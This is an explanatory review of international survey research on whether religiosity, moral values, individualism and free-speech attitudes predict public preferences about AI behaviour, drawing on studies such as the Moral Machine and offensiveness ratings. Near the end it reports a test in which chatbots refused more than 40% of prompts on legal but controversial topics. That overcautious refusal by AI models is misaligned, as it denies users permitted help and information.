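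The result also held within countries. The researchers trained ten models for each country and listed the ten most informative questions for each model. The science question appeared on at least half of the lists in 20 of the 24 countries. The next most frequent item, the respondent's gender, appeared that often in only five. Secular values appeared often in just a few countries.

One likely reason is that the science question is similar to the AI question. Someone who thinks technology improves the world will usually include AI in that judgment, while belief in God implies no particular view of AI. The map's secular-rational axis also doesn't cover science, so a devout engineer can score as traditional and still be enthusiastic about new technology.

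Even optimism about science was not a predictor in every country. The researchers compared people in the same country who differed by one standard deviation in that optimism but were alike on the other ten themes.

| Group | How much more likely the optimist is to call AI good |
|---|---|
| Religious-traditional | No clear difference (the estimate is slightly negative) |
| Mixed | 8.0 percentage points |
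| Secular | 14.3 percentage points |

The religious-traditional countries were the least optimistic about science on average, yet they had the most favorable view of AI. If a developer learned that Canadians and Swedes who are optimistic about science tend to like AI, and then used national science optimism to predict opinion in Egypt or Bangladesh, they would wrongly expect those publics to be unusually negative. This would be the reverse of the ecological fallacy, because it applies a pattern among individuals to differences between countries.

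The link between being secular and favoring AI may even change direction between groups of countries. In the secular countries, more secular people were somewhat more favorable toward AI, while in the religious-traditional countries the estimate was negative. The evidence for a real difference between the groups is borderline, as it just missed significance after correction for the number of tests (q = 0.052, where q is a corrected p-value). The difference was significant when the researchers kept only questions with enough answers in all 24 countries, but not when they kept only the 16 countries where interviews began in 2024.

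Flanders and Nungsari suggest that how secularism affects views of AI depends on what people take AI to stand for. Secular people might welcome it as a break with inherited authority, or distrust it because it moves decisions away from accountable institutions. The survey can't distinguish these readings because it had no question about what people had in mind when they heard "AI". If secularism makes some people more favorable to AI and others less, the two effects partly cancel out in a country's average score.

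### People who had never heard of AI

The favorable shares leave out everyone who didn't judge AI either way, including 4,730 respondents who said they had never heard of it. Leaving them out affects the groups unequally. Among people who either gave an opinion or said they had never heard of AI, the share who had never heard of it was 17.5% in the religious-traditional group, 13.0% in the mixed group and 5.8% in the secular group.

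Including them in the total changes the order. In the religious-traditional group, 65.7% of the remaining 82.5% is about 54% of everyone. The same calculation gives about 50% for the mixed group and 57% for the secular group, which now comes first. (These are approximations, because they multiply group averages instead of each country's own figures.)

Neither order is correct, because people who have never heard of AI are neither for nor against it. The comparison depends on how they would judge AI once they knew about it. If they would judge it the same way in both groups, the religious-traditional group stays ahead of the secular group as long as more than about 28% of them would consider AI good. That seems likely, since well over half of people with an opinion consider it good. But people who haven't heard of AI probably have less education and less access to news than their neighbors,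 so their opinions could differ.

The counts are also unreliable. In Morocco and Singapore, no respondent is recorded as not having heard of AI, which more likely reflects how interviewers asked or coded the question than universal awareness. Morocco's zero lowers the religious-traditional group's average to 17.5%. If countries count equally, the other three average about 23%. Elsewhere, people who had never heard of AI may have answered "don't know" instead. Counting "don't know" together with "not heard" changes one country's share of people able to judge AI by 32.4 percentage points, several times the differences between the groups.

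### Fear of AI judges, doctors and clergy

A general question about humanity might miss differences that appear when people think of a specific job. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

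Fear of AI was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, averaging more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, averaging less than 53. Countries with large religious majorities were therefore among both the most and the least fearful. People in different countries agreed more about which jobs they feared AI doing. AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17.

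Dong and colleagues tested established value scores by correlating fear of AI in each occupation with national religiosity, cultural looseness and five of Hofstede's six dimensions, including individualism. They also tested income and other indices. No correlation was significant for any occupation. The result for religious workers is the most informative, because a country's religiosity seems most likely to matter when a machine performs sacred rituals.

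Noise in the national averages can't explain this result. The researchers created 20 artificial countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample, and the real countries differed far more from each other than the artificial ones did, so there was plenty of variation for the value scores to explain. But with only 20 countries, the study would have had about a 60% chance of detecting a true correlation with religiosity of 0.5, and only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.3. The findings therefore count against a strong relation but not against a weak one.

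A better explanation for fear of AI was how many of a job's requirements participants thought AI could meet. Participants also rated how much a good holder of each job should have eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. If someone thinks a judge's fairness should be 90 out of 100 and AI could reach 70, AI falls short on that trait. Each additional requirement that AI could meet, out of the eight, was associated with about one point less fear.

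For individuals, this explains almost none of the variation (0.4%), but it explains about 40% of the variation in the average fear of each job in each country. Much of that is because some jobs are feared more than others everywhere, and accounting for this reduced the figure to about 15%. That is still more than any of the value scores explained. Asking what qualities people in a country want in a doctor or a teacher may therefore be more useful to a developer than asking how religious the country is. Those wishes differ between countries, and they are much closer to a preference about how an AI in that role should behave.

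### Which roles would people give to an AI?

A larger survey illustrates that fear and willingness are not simply opposites. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries, surveyed in the summer of 2023. They said whether they agreed with four statements, such as "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor."

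| Role for the AI | Average agreement | Lowest country | Highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion for day-to-day tasks | 75.7% | 50.8% | 89.2% |
| Adviser on a minor mental health problem | 60.6% | 33.0% | 85.9% |
| Teacher for one's child | 49.8% | 24.9% | 77.4% |
| Doctor | 45.3% | 25.6% | 71.3% |

Willingness varies greatly between countries. Accounting for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information reduced this variation by about 28%, but the most and least willing countries were still nearly 30 percentage points apart. By comparison, the widest gap between men and women, on the AI doctor, was 14.5 points.

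The order of countries only partly follows religion. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and India are near the top, and the more secular France, Sweden and United Kingdom are near the bottom, but China is also near the top and is largely secular. The map's other axis would sort these seven countries better, because the top four all lean further toward survival values than the bottom three. However, seven countries picked from the two ends of a list of 35 can't establish that survival values explain the order, and these countries also differ in wealth, access to doctors and political system.

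Yankouskaya and colleagues didn't include value scores or any country characteristics in their analysis, and they name religiosity among the factors they left out. They suggest that strict social norms, trust in institutions, overstretched health services and governments that present AI as national progress could explain the differences, but they didn't test these explanations.

*Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second analysis of the same survey, which grouped the countries into nine cultural clusters. The share willing to use an AI companion was 62.5% in the sub-Saharan African cluster and 32.9% in the Nordic one. For an AI teacher, it was 38.1% in the Arab-Islamic cluster and 17.5% in the Nordic one. These figures show that regions differ, but the cluster names are not measurements of people's values.

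The Nordic figures also don't match the table above, where even the lowest country shares are 50.8% for a companion and 24.9% for a teacher. The two analyses presumably counted answers such as "somewhat agree" differently, so readers can compare the order of the regions between them but not the size of the shares.

The two international studies seem to conflict on India and Saudi Arabia. Dong and colleagues found that people in these countries are among the most afraid of AI in human jobs, while Yankouskaya and colleagues found that they are among the most willing to give AI such roles. People there may expect AI to be both useful and dangerous. They may also tend to choose high numbers and agree with statements, whatever the topic. In the survey of 35 countries, agreeing always meant accepting the AI, so this habit would raise all four shares.

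China doesn't fit the second explanation, because its people reported little fear and great willingness, so answering habits probably don't explain everything. A partial check would be to compare how each country ranks the roles instead of how highly it rates them. Dong and colleagues point out that their public data allow this. The issue is critical for a test of value dimensions. If religious publics also tend to agree more with survey statements, a value score could appear to predict views of AI when it really predicts how people fill in questionnaires.

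### Most disagreement is inside countries

A third international survey gives another reason to be cautious about country scores of any kind. The International Social Survey Programme asked adults in 29 countries how worried they were that AI and other machines would take over many jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) found that differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in about 42,000 people's answers. The rest was between people in the same country.

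This limits how much of the difference between individuals any value score could explain, as in the survey on emotional support. National averages can still differ a lot. In the type of model Bautista and colleagues used, a share of 6% means a typical country is about 11 percentage points from the average. The percentage of people worried about jobs ranged from roughly 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. A developer choosing a default for a whole country could reasonably care about a gap of that size.

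The report compares the countries without using any value measures. Finland and the Philippines would fit the idea that secular publics worry less about AI, though the roles survey seems to suggest the reverse. The two countries also differ greatly in income and social protection, which are more obvious reasons to worry about losing a job. The order of countries also changes with the question. Americans worried more than average about jobs and driverless cars but were close to the average on robotic surgery, while people in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with both technologies.

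Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed Pew's telephone interviews with 32,330 adults in 20 economies, conducted between December 2019 and March 2020. They measured each person's religiosity by combining how often they attended religious services with how important religion was in their life. Religiosity was significantly related to whether people thought AI was good for society, but the effect was small, as were the effects of the other factors, including support for science. Differences between the economies again explained only 5 to 7% of the variation, although the favorable share ranged from 43.4% to 84.5%. The interviews took place almost three years before ChatGPT appeared, when few respondents had knowingly talked to an AI.

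Religions may also differ in what they lead people to think about machines. Rice and Wu cite research by Ikari and colleagues in which more religious Americans felt less moral concern for robots, whereas more religious Japanese people felt more, which may have to do with Shinto animism. The Inglehart–Welzel map measures how important God is to people, but a devout Baptist and a devout Shintoist could give the same answer while wanting very different things from AI.

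## Do moral values predict how people want AI to weigh harm and fairness?

Moral values should predict what people want from AI better than religiosity does, because they concern what people find harmful, unfair or degrading, and an AI often has to act on such judgments. In the best-known study, on self-driving cars, countries' preferences matched older measures of culture. A study of offensive language, which is closer to what chatbots deal with, found that moral values help explain why individuals disagree, but not clearly why countries do.

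### Six kinds of moral concern

According to moral foundations theory, people everywhere share a few kinds of moral intuition but give them different weight. The original theory had five of these foundations, including fairness. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) split fairness into equality and proportionality, because a person can want hard work to be rewarded without wanting everyone to end up with the same amount. They also wrote a new questionnaire with six statements for each foundation. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them.

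The last column of the table gives examples of what each concern might lead a person to want from an AI. These examples are not part of the questionnaire.

| Foundation | Concern | A possible wish about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others | Refuse to write a cruel joke about a classmate |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Advise a team to share a bonus equally |
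| Proportionality | Rewards that match contribution | Advise a team to share it by how much each person did |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group | Avoid mocking the user's country |
| Authority | Respect for legitimate authority and tradition | Tell a teenager to obey their parents |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation | Decline to write sexual stories |

On the older questionnaire, people in South, East and Southeast Asia scored higher than Westerners on loyalty and purity, but about the same on the other foundations. Even these differences were small, and the participants were volunteers who answered in English on an academic website.

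For the new questionnaire, Atari and colleagues surveyed 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. They checked whether people with the same level of concern for a moral foundation answer its statements the same way in different countries. Five of the six foundations passed this check, but purity did not. In 45 of the 114 combinations of purity statement and country, agreement was higher or lower than people's overall concern for purity would suggest. That is nearly 40%, above the 25% the researchers accept, so they advise caution when comparing countries' purity scores.

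The relationships between the foundations also vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, people who care more about equality also tend to care more about proportionality (a correlation of 0.47), but in Belgium the two are unrelated (−0.04). A high national score on equality therefore doesn't show what people would choose when equality and proportionality conflict, as they do when a team asks an AI how to share a bonus.

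National averages also hide political divisions. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* notes that progressives prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity much higher than progressives do. A country with a moderate purity score may contain one large group that wants a prudish chatbot and another that would find it annoying.

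### The Moral Machine

Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people visited a website called the Moral Machine and decided whom a self-driving car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes the results. In one dilemma, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the light. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Unlike most international surveys on AI, the site collected preferences about what a machine should do.

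A session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and two focused on each of six contrasts: humans and pets, more and fewer people, young and old, women and men, fit and unfit, and high and low social status. To measure three more preferences, for nine in total, the site randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

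The researchers compared countries as follows:

1. Assign each decision to a country using the visitor's internet address, and keep the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents.
2. For each contrast, subtract the probability of sparing one kind of character from the probability of sparing the other. Worldwide, young characters came out 0.49 ahead of elderly ones. In a choice between the two, that means people spared the young about 75% of the time and the elderly about 25%.
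3. Put the nine differences on a common scale, so that each country has nine comparable scores.
4. Merge the countries with the most similar scores into groups, then merge similar groups, until only a few remain.

This produced three clusters.

| Cluster | Includes | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for letting the car stay on course |
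| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for sparing the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

To compare this pattern with the Inglehart–Welzel map, Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters and paired each with one of nine cultural groups on the map. In the best pairing, 54% of the countries belonged to the cultural group paired with their cluster, far more than when the researchers assigned countries to clusters at random. Surprisingly, Vietnam, Tunisia and Qatar were in the same cluster as the United States and the United Kingdom.

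These preferences seem to match the map's cultural zones more than its secular axis. Even the nine smaller clusters include one that groups secular Japan and Taiwan with Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, which are far more religious. If secular values strongly shaped these preferences, those countries should be far apart.

### Individualism and cultural distance

Individualism predicted the preferences better. Across 87 countries, Hofstede's individualism scores correlated at 0.50 with the preference for sparing more people, 0.47 with sparing humans over pets and 0.43 with sparing the young. With that many countries, correlations above about 0.21 are statistically significant. The researchers suggest that individualist cultures prefer sparing more people because they stress the value of each person, while collectivist cultures stress respect for older members of the community.

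This is the strongest match so far between a value dimension and a preference about machine behavior, since much of the other evidence on individualism comes from fewer than ten countries. Still, countries differ only in how strongly people prefer to spare the larger group. National figures for this preference range from roughly 0.4 to 0.6, which means that people chose the larger group about 70% of the time at the low end and 80% at the high end. A carmaker that programmed its cars to save the larger group would be following the majority at both ends.

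The correlation is also too weak to predict a country's preference precisely. A correlation of 0.50 reduces the typical error by only about 13% compared with guessing the average of all countries. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the data. If 100 people in a country each complete one session, the country's figure for age depends on about 200 decisions and has a standard error of around 0.06, which is large when countries differ by at most about 0.2.

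Better institutions seem to be at most part of the explanation. The rule of law, an index of how much people trust and follow laws and courts, had a correlation of only 0.23 with the preference for sparing more people. Its correlations were stronger for preferences more closely related to law. People in countries with a stronger rule of law were more inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed legally (0.30) and less inclined to favor people of high status (−0.30).

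The researchers also used a measure of the cultural distance between two populations, which combines many World Values Survey questions into one number. The more culturally distant a country was from the United States, the more its choices in the dilemmas differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. The relation held when the researchers accounted for geographic distance.

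In the survey by Atari and colleagues, New Zealand's cultural distance from the United States is 0.05 and Egypt's is 0.23. If both countries were the same geographic distance from the United States, the regression would predict Egypt's preferences to be about 1.7 units farther from American ones than New Zealand's. The countries whose preferences differ most from Americans' are about 6 units away. But the regression explains only 18% of the variation, and it doesn't show how Egyptians' preferences differ. Two countries' preferences can be equally far from Americans' even if people in one care more than Americans about sparing the young and people in the other care less.

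A measure of shared ancestry did at least as well before any adjustment, with a correlation of 0.58, although for a larger set of countries. It uses genes that don't affect behavior, so it reflects how long ago populations separated. Countries with a common history tend to share many things besides values, including laws and religion, any of which could lead people to similar choices.

### Who took part?

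Anyone could visit the site, and its visitors were not typical of their countries. About 70% of the people who filled in an optional survey were men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They add that the participants probably resemble the internet users who are interested in driverless cars and likely to adopt them early.

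The researchers also tested how much the sample's imbalance matters in the United States. They gave more weight to underrepresented groups, such as older women with low incomes, until the sample matched the population on age, gender, income and education. Apart from the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the order of the preferences stayed the same and their size changed little. This is reassuring, but it depends on visitors to such a site thinking like demographically similar people who don't visit it, and the researchers checked only one of the 130 countries.

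The bias could have weakened some correlations and created others. If young graduates in different countries are unusually alike, the true correlation with individualism is stronger than 0.50. People in countries with high income inequality were more inclined to spare high-status characters, but the researchers point out that wealthier people may be especially overrepresented in the samples from those countries. Those visitors could have been sparing people like themselves.

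### Forced choices between victims

The dilemmas gave people no way to say that the car should ignore age, gender or status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom how to program self-driving cars. Half had to choose between two groups, such as men and women, while the others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

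When forced to choose, 87.7% of people saved women over men, much as on the original site, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, the exception being whether to save more people over fewer.

In a reply published with the critique by Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues object to the wording of the options. The first two stated that the car would kill someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They note that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study, 92.6% still wanted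 the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

The reply also presents new data from 585,531 people who, after a session, used sliders to show how much each contrast should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Most people put gender and fitness there, as Bigman and Gray would expect. The preferences for saving more people, the young and those crossing legally remained strong. The exception was social status, where people had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equality on the slider. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, so anyone who wanted equal treatment had to notice this and drag it to the middle. The sliders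 may therefore understate the wish for equality.

This dispute casts more doubt on individualism's correlation with sparing the young than on its correlation with saving more people. The latter is fairly safe, because most people want the car to consider numbers even when they can decline. For age, suppose people in one country spare the young 80% of the time and people in another 70%. If 80% of people in both countries would rather have the car ignore age and the rest choose as before, only 16% and 14% want it to favor the young, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two countries, both highly individualist, so their study doesn't show whether this happens in collectivist countries.

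The equality foundation may not predict who wants AI to treat people equally, because all six of its statements in the new questionnaire are about sharing money, rewards or resources. A person who is comfortable with large differences in income could still want a self-driving car to ignore whether a pedestrian is rich.

### What people find offensive

Chatbots constantly have to judge what language is acceptable. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested whether moral foundations explain why people in different places disagree about this. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries across eight regions. Each person rated 40 English social media comments, five of which were attention checks, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Participants then filled in the new moral foundations questionnaire.

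On a scale from 0 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive), average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere, a group of East and Southeast Asian countries (both 0.80). Ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The regions differed somewhat less among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language, so part of the disagreement may be about what "offensive" means.

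These regions are rough categories. Each contains only two to four countries, according to *D3CODE* (2024), which describes the dataset. China's average was below 0.6, so low that the researchers suspected its participants were unusual and repeated the main analyses without them.

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. People typically differed from their country's average by about 0.8 points on the rating scale, while countries differed from the overall average by about 0.25 points.

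Davani and colleagues ran a mediation analysis for each moral foundation to test whether regional differences in that moral concern partly explain regional differences in ratings. Only care and purity, of the six foundations, had significant effects. The effects were about 0.034 points for care and 0.007 for purity, compared with a gap of 0.39 points between the most and least sensitive regions.

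The results for individuals give a higher estimate. People whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and those one point above average on purity rated them 0.05 points more offensive. Suppose one region scores a full point higher than another on purity and half a point higher on care, which would be a large difference because most people everywhere score high on care. The two foundations would then explain 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12 points, or about 30% of the largest regional gap. Even this estimate probably counts some of the effect twice, because people who score high on one foundation may also score high on the other.

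The evidence for purity is weaker than the evidence for care. Purity scores are hard to compare between countries, and one of the six purity statements is about being upset when people use foul language. People who agree with that statement will naturally find rude comments more offensive, so part of the relation may be built into the questionnaire. None of the care statements has this problem. The care effect is also unlikely to come from a habit of choosing high numbers, because that habit should have produced effects for all six foundations.

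The evidence is weaker for countries than for individuals, and the country-level results matter more for predicting a whole public's preferences. Neither a country's average care score (a coefficient of 0.27, p = 0.087) nor its average purity score (0.05, p = 0.53) significantly predicted its ratings. With only 21 countries, the estimate for care is compatible with anything from no effect to one four times as large as among individuals. Countries with more concern about harm may be more easily offended, but the data don't establish this.

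Davani and colleagues also tested the older measures of culture, and the results conflicted. People in countries with higher individualism scores found the comments more offensive, but people in countries culturally closer to the United States, which has the highest individualism score, tended to find them less offensive. The second relation was significant only when China was excluded. China may also explain part of the first, because it combines a low individualism score with by far the lowest offensiveness ratings. The choice of measure can therefore reverse the prediction for a country that hasn't been surveyed.

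These ratings measure how offensive people find comments written by others, which doesn't establish what they want a chatbot to refuse to write. A novelist may find a slur deeply offensive and still want help writing a racist character's dialogue. Developers nevertheless use such ratings to build filters. The researchers found that one commercial filter, Perspective API, agreed most with the majority ratings in Latin America and the Arab countries and least with those in Oceania and the Sinosphere. A chatbot that relied on this filter might block remarks that most Australians consider harmless.

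The study could have measured preferences about AI behavior by also asking, for each comment, whether a chatbot should write it if a user asks. If care scores predicted the answers as well as they predicted offense, moral foundations would be useful for setting refusal rules, at least for individual users. Researchers could test the two kinds of fairness in a similar way, by asking whether an AI should advise a team to share a bonus equally or according to each person's work.

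## Do free speech surveys predict tolerance for permissive chatbots?

A person can find a remark offensive and still think others should be free to make it. Free speech surveys measure this tolerance, which none of the three main value frameworks covers. One prediction is that publics willing to let people mock a religion or insult the flag will also let a chatbot write such things on request. If so, developers could use free speech scores to decide how permissive a chatbot should be in countries where nobody has surveyed people about AI.

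One large survey asked about both human speech and AI-generated content. Its results count against the prediction, most clearly for fake images and videos of politicians.

### Support for human speech in 33 countries

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranks 33 countries by how strongly their people support free speech. The polling company YouGov and its partners ran the survey in October 2024. According to a podcast by FIRE, an American free speech group, it had about 52,000 participants, an average of nearly 1,600 per country.

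The index combines eight questions. Three ask whether it is important that people can speak, media can report and everyone can use the internet without government censorship. The other five ask whether people should be able to make statements that criticize the government, offend religion, offend minority groups, support homosexual relationships or insult the national flag. A country's score is roughly the average percentage of its respondents who gave the answer favoring free speech.

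In The Future of Free Speech's *Global Survey 2025* (2025), Norway scores highest at 87.9, followed by Denmark, Hungary, Sweden and Venezuela. Jordan is last at about 54, and Malaysia (55.4), Indonesia (56.8) and Pakistan (57.0) also score low. The order partly resembles the self-expression axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, with Scandinavia at one end and Jordan at the other. Some of that resemblance comes from overlap between the two measures, because people who accept homosexuality, one of the map's ten indicators, will usually also accept statements in favor of it.

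An average of eight questions can obscure the answers most relevant to chatbots. Across the 33 countries, median support for allowing criticism of the government is 90%, and few chatbot users would object to a reply that criticizes a minister. *Who in The World Supports Free Speech* (Skaaning and Krishnarajan, 2025) reports lower and more divided support for allowing statements that offend minorities or one's own religion. Two countries could both score 75 even if their publics differed on these statements. In one, 75% of people might support allowing each kind of speech. In the other, everyone might support allowing half the kinds, but only half the people support allowing the rest, including the offensive statements, so the first public would tolerate a ruder chatbot.

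People also protect some kinds of speech more than others. In Reason's *Survey*, 76% of American voters who supported Trump and 54% of those who supported Harris would allow speech that offends minorities. Harris supporters were more willing to allow speech supporting homosexual relationships, at 83% compared with 78% of Trump supporters. A single national score can't show which kinds of speech people tolerate.

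Answers to free speech surveys can also change quickly, so a developer relying on them would need recent ones. NextShark's *Less young Americans support free speech, global survey finds* reports that the share of young Americans who would allow insults to the flag fell from 71% in 2021 to 43%. Countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map are much more stable.

Pew Research Center (2015) built an index from eight questions, including one on sexually explicit statements, which chatbots often refuse to write. Pew didn't ask that question in Malaysia, so it gave the country no score. The United States had the highest average, 5.73 out of 8, and Senegal the lowest, 2.06. Americans rank only ninth on the 2025 index, but the questions and countries differ. Pew's more recent *Free Expression Seen as Important Globally* (2025) draws on nationally representative samples totaling 40,494 adults outside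 the United States. It covers press, speech and internet freedom in general, so it is less useful for predicting how people would judge a particular chatbot reply.

### What the same people would let AI create

The 2024 survey also included questions about whether generative AI should be able to create certain content, such as material that offends religion or minorities, insults to the national flag, and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) of politicians. In every country, fewer than half of respondents supported AI content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the flag, according to FIRE's *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*. Deepfakes had the least support, at most 38% in any country and 21.5% in the United States.

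Support is much higher for human speech. About three-quarters or more of both Trump and Harris voters would allow a person to make statements that offend their religion. Unless voters differ greatly from other Americans, many people who would let a person say such things would not let an AI write them. Jacob Mchangama, the think tank's executive director, also told the reporter Angele Latham that most Americans would allow a person to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow an AI to do so.

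The order of countries is a better test of the prediction than their overall tolerance for AI. If every public were 40 points stricter with AI than with people, the order would stay the same, and free speech scores would still predict which publics want a more permissive chatbot.

The Wire's *India Ranks 24th Among 33 Countries* calls that order "fundamentally different" for deepfakes and names five of the most tolerant publics and five of the least tolerant. The table adds their scores for human speech from The Future of Free Speech.

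| Tolerance of political deepfakes | Free speech scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | Hungary 85.5, South Korea 77.8, Taiwan 73.4, India 62.6, Indonesia 56.8 | 71.2 |
| Among the lowest | Venezuela 81.8, Chile 81.3, United Kingdom 80.9, France 74.9, Germany 74.8 | 78.7 |

The five publics least tolerant of deepfakes score 7.5 points higher on free speech than the five most tolerant. With only five countries in each group, the gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that support for free speech makes people stricter about AI. But it is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Scores across the 33 countries have a standard deviation of about 10 points, so if free speech and tolerance of deepfakes had a correlation of 0.5, the five most tolerant publics should score about 15 points *higher* than the five least tolerant.

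Deepfakes are a special case because they can deceive people about a real person, so someone might reject them and still want a chatbot to tell jokes about priests. But NextShark describes a similar ranking of countries for AI-generated speech in general, with India and Pakistan among the most permissive and Japan and France among the least. India and Pakistan rank 24th and 29th on human speech, below Japan (20th) and France (14th).

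Baloch (2025) stresses in *Between index and illusion* that Pakistanis have little tolerance for AI content that targets religion, minorities or national symbols. Pakistan can still be among the most permissive countries, since a country can rank near the top of a list on which none reaches 50%.

Enthusiasm for AI may explain India's position better than Indians' views on speech do. In the survey by Yankouskaya and colleagues, Indians were also among the most willing to accept an AI as a doctor or teacher. A habit of agreeing with survey questions is a less likely explanation, because it should have raised India's free speech score too.

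The survey also asked who should regulate AI. In every country except Taiwan, the most common answer was governments and technology companies together. People had been less willing to involve governments in regulating social media. Skaaning and Krishnarajan's *Who Cares about Free Speech* found that in the 2021 survey, people in two-thirds of the countries preferred to leave this regulation to the companies alone.

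### Removing a post and refusing a request

Surveys on content moderation might be a better guide than free speech surveys, because they ask what companies should do. When a platform removes a post or a chatbot refuses a request, a company decides that some content should not reach someone. But someone has already written the post for an audience, whereas the chatbot declines to help with a text that the user can still write alone. When the user wants information, a refusal is more like a search engine leaving out a result.

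heise's *Social media* describes a survey of about 1,300 people in each of ten countries: six in Europe, plus the United States, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. Overall, 44% thought that people should be able to spread news that the government considers false, and 45% considered regulation the right way to limit hate speech. The countries differed widely.

| Opinion | Higher share | Lower share |
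|---|---|---|
| Hate speech needs regulation | France, 69% | Sweden, 32% |
| Users should be able to post false news | Greece, 59% | United Kingdom, 31% |

The difference between France and Sweden fits their free speech scores, with Sweden's almost eight points higher. But Britons rank seventh of 33 on free speech, and fewer than a third of them would let users post false news. So even for human speech, a general score can be a poor guide to attitudes about a particular kind of content. It is probably no more reliable for chatbots, which have separate rules for insults, false claims and dangerous instructions.

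*User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) surveyed a representative sample of American adults about misleading and offensive search results. Respondents broadly supported informing users about such results but were more divided over ranking them lower or removing them, and more than 10% strongly opposed removal. A chatbot can likewise answer and add a warning. If a survey offers only "allow" and "refuse", people who would prefer a warning have to choose one of the two, so a country where many people want warnings could look either strict or permissive.

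### Why someone might hold a chatbot to a different standard

Free speech is usually a right against the government. Three of the index's eight questions mention government censorship, and a person can oppose censorship without thinking that every company must help write every text. A chatbot's refusal doesn't punish users or stop them from publishing their own words. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt acknowledge that companies may have good reasons for restrictive policies, such as protecting their reputation or avoiding content that would offend some of a global audience.

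The harm can differ too. Someone may tolerate a neighbor's occasional insults against a minority but worry about software that could produce thousands of them in an hour. People who value free speech because humans have opinions to express may also see nothing to protect in a machine's output.

People who defend free speech so that audiences can hear unpopular arguments have a reason to reject this distinction and to object to many chatbot refusals. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that most users rely on a few chatbots, and that AI is becoming part of search engines, email and word processors, so one company's refusals can limit what many people find out. In 2024, the think tank The Future of Free Speech sent chatbots 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as transgender athletes in women's sports. According to FIRE, the chatbots refused more than 40% of them, and about 25%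 when the test was repeated a year later.

There are also reasons to be *more* permissive with a chatbot than with a person. An insult to a religion in a private chat reaches only the user who asked for it. One of the six criteria in the Rabat Plan of Action, a standard for balancing free expression against incitement to hatred, is how widely the speech spreads. The Future of Free Speech (2023) concluded that spread is probably less of a concern for generative AI than for social media. A believer who wants a ban on public blasphemy might therefore not mind a chatbot writing a blasphemous character's lines for a novelist. People in countries where speaking openly risks punishment may especially value a chatbot that discusses forbidden subjects in private.

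Evidence from individuals suggests that support for free speech and support for permissive AI are largely separate. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* asked 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans how important it was, when choosing an AI service, that it has measures against illegal, dangerous or harmful content. People who supported free speech more strongly rated these measures slightly more important, by about 0.08 points on a seven-point scale for each extra point of support. The researchers suggest that people don't see AI output as equivalent to human speech. The question's grouping of illegal, dangerous and harmful content may also have contributed, because a person can defend offensive jokes and still want an AI to withhold instructions for a bomb.

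The national averages show the opposite pattern. Germans supported free speech more than Americans did (5.87 against 5.56) but cared less about safety measures (5.29 against 5.65). However, two countries are too few to establish a relation.

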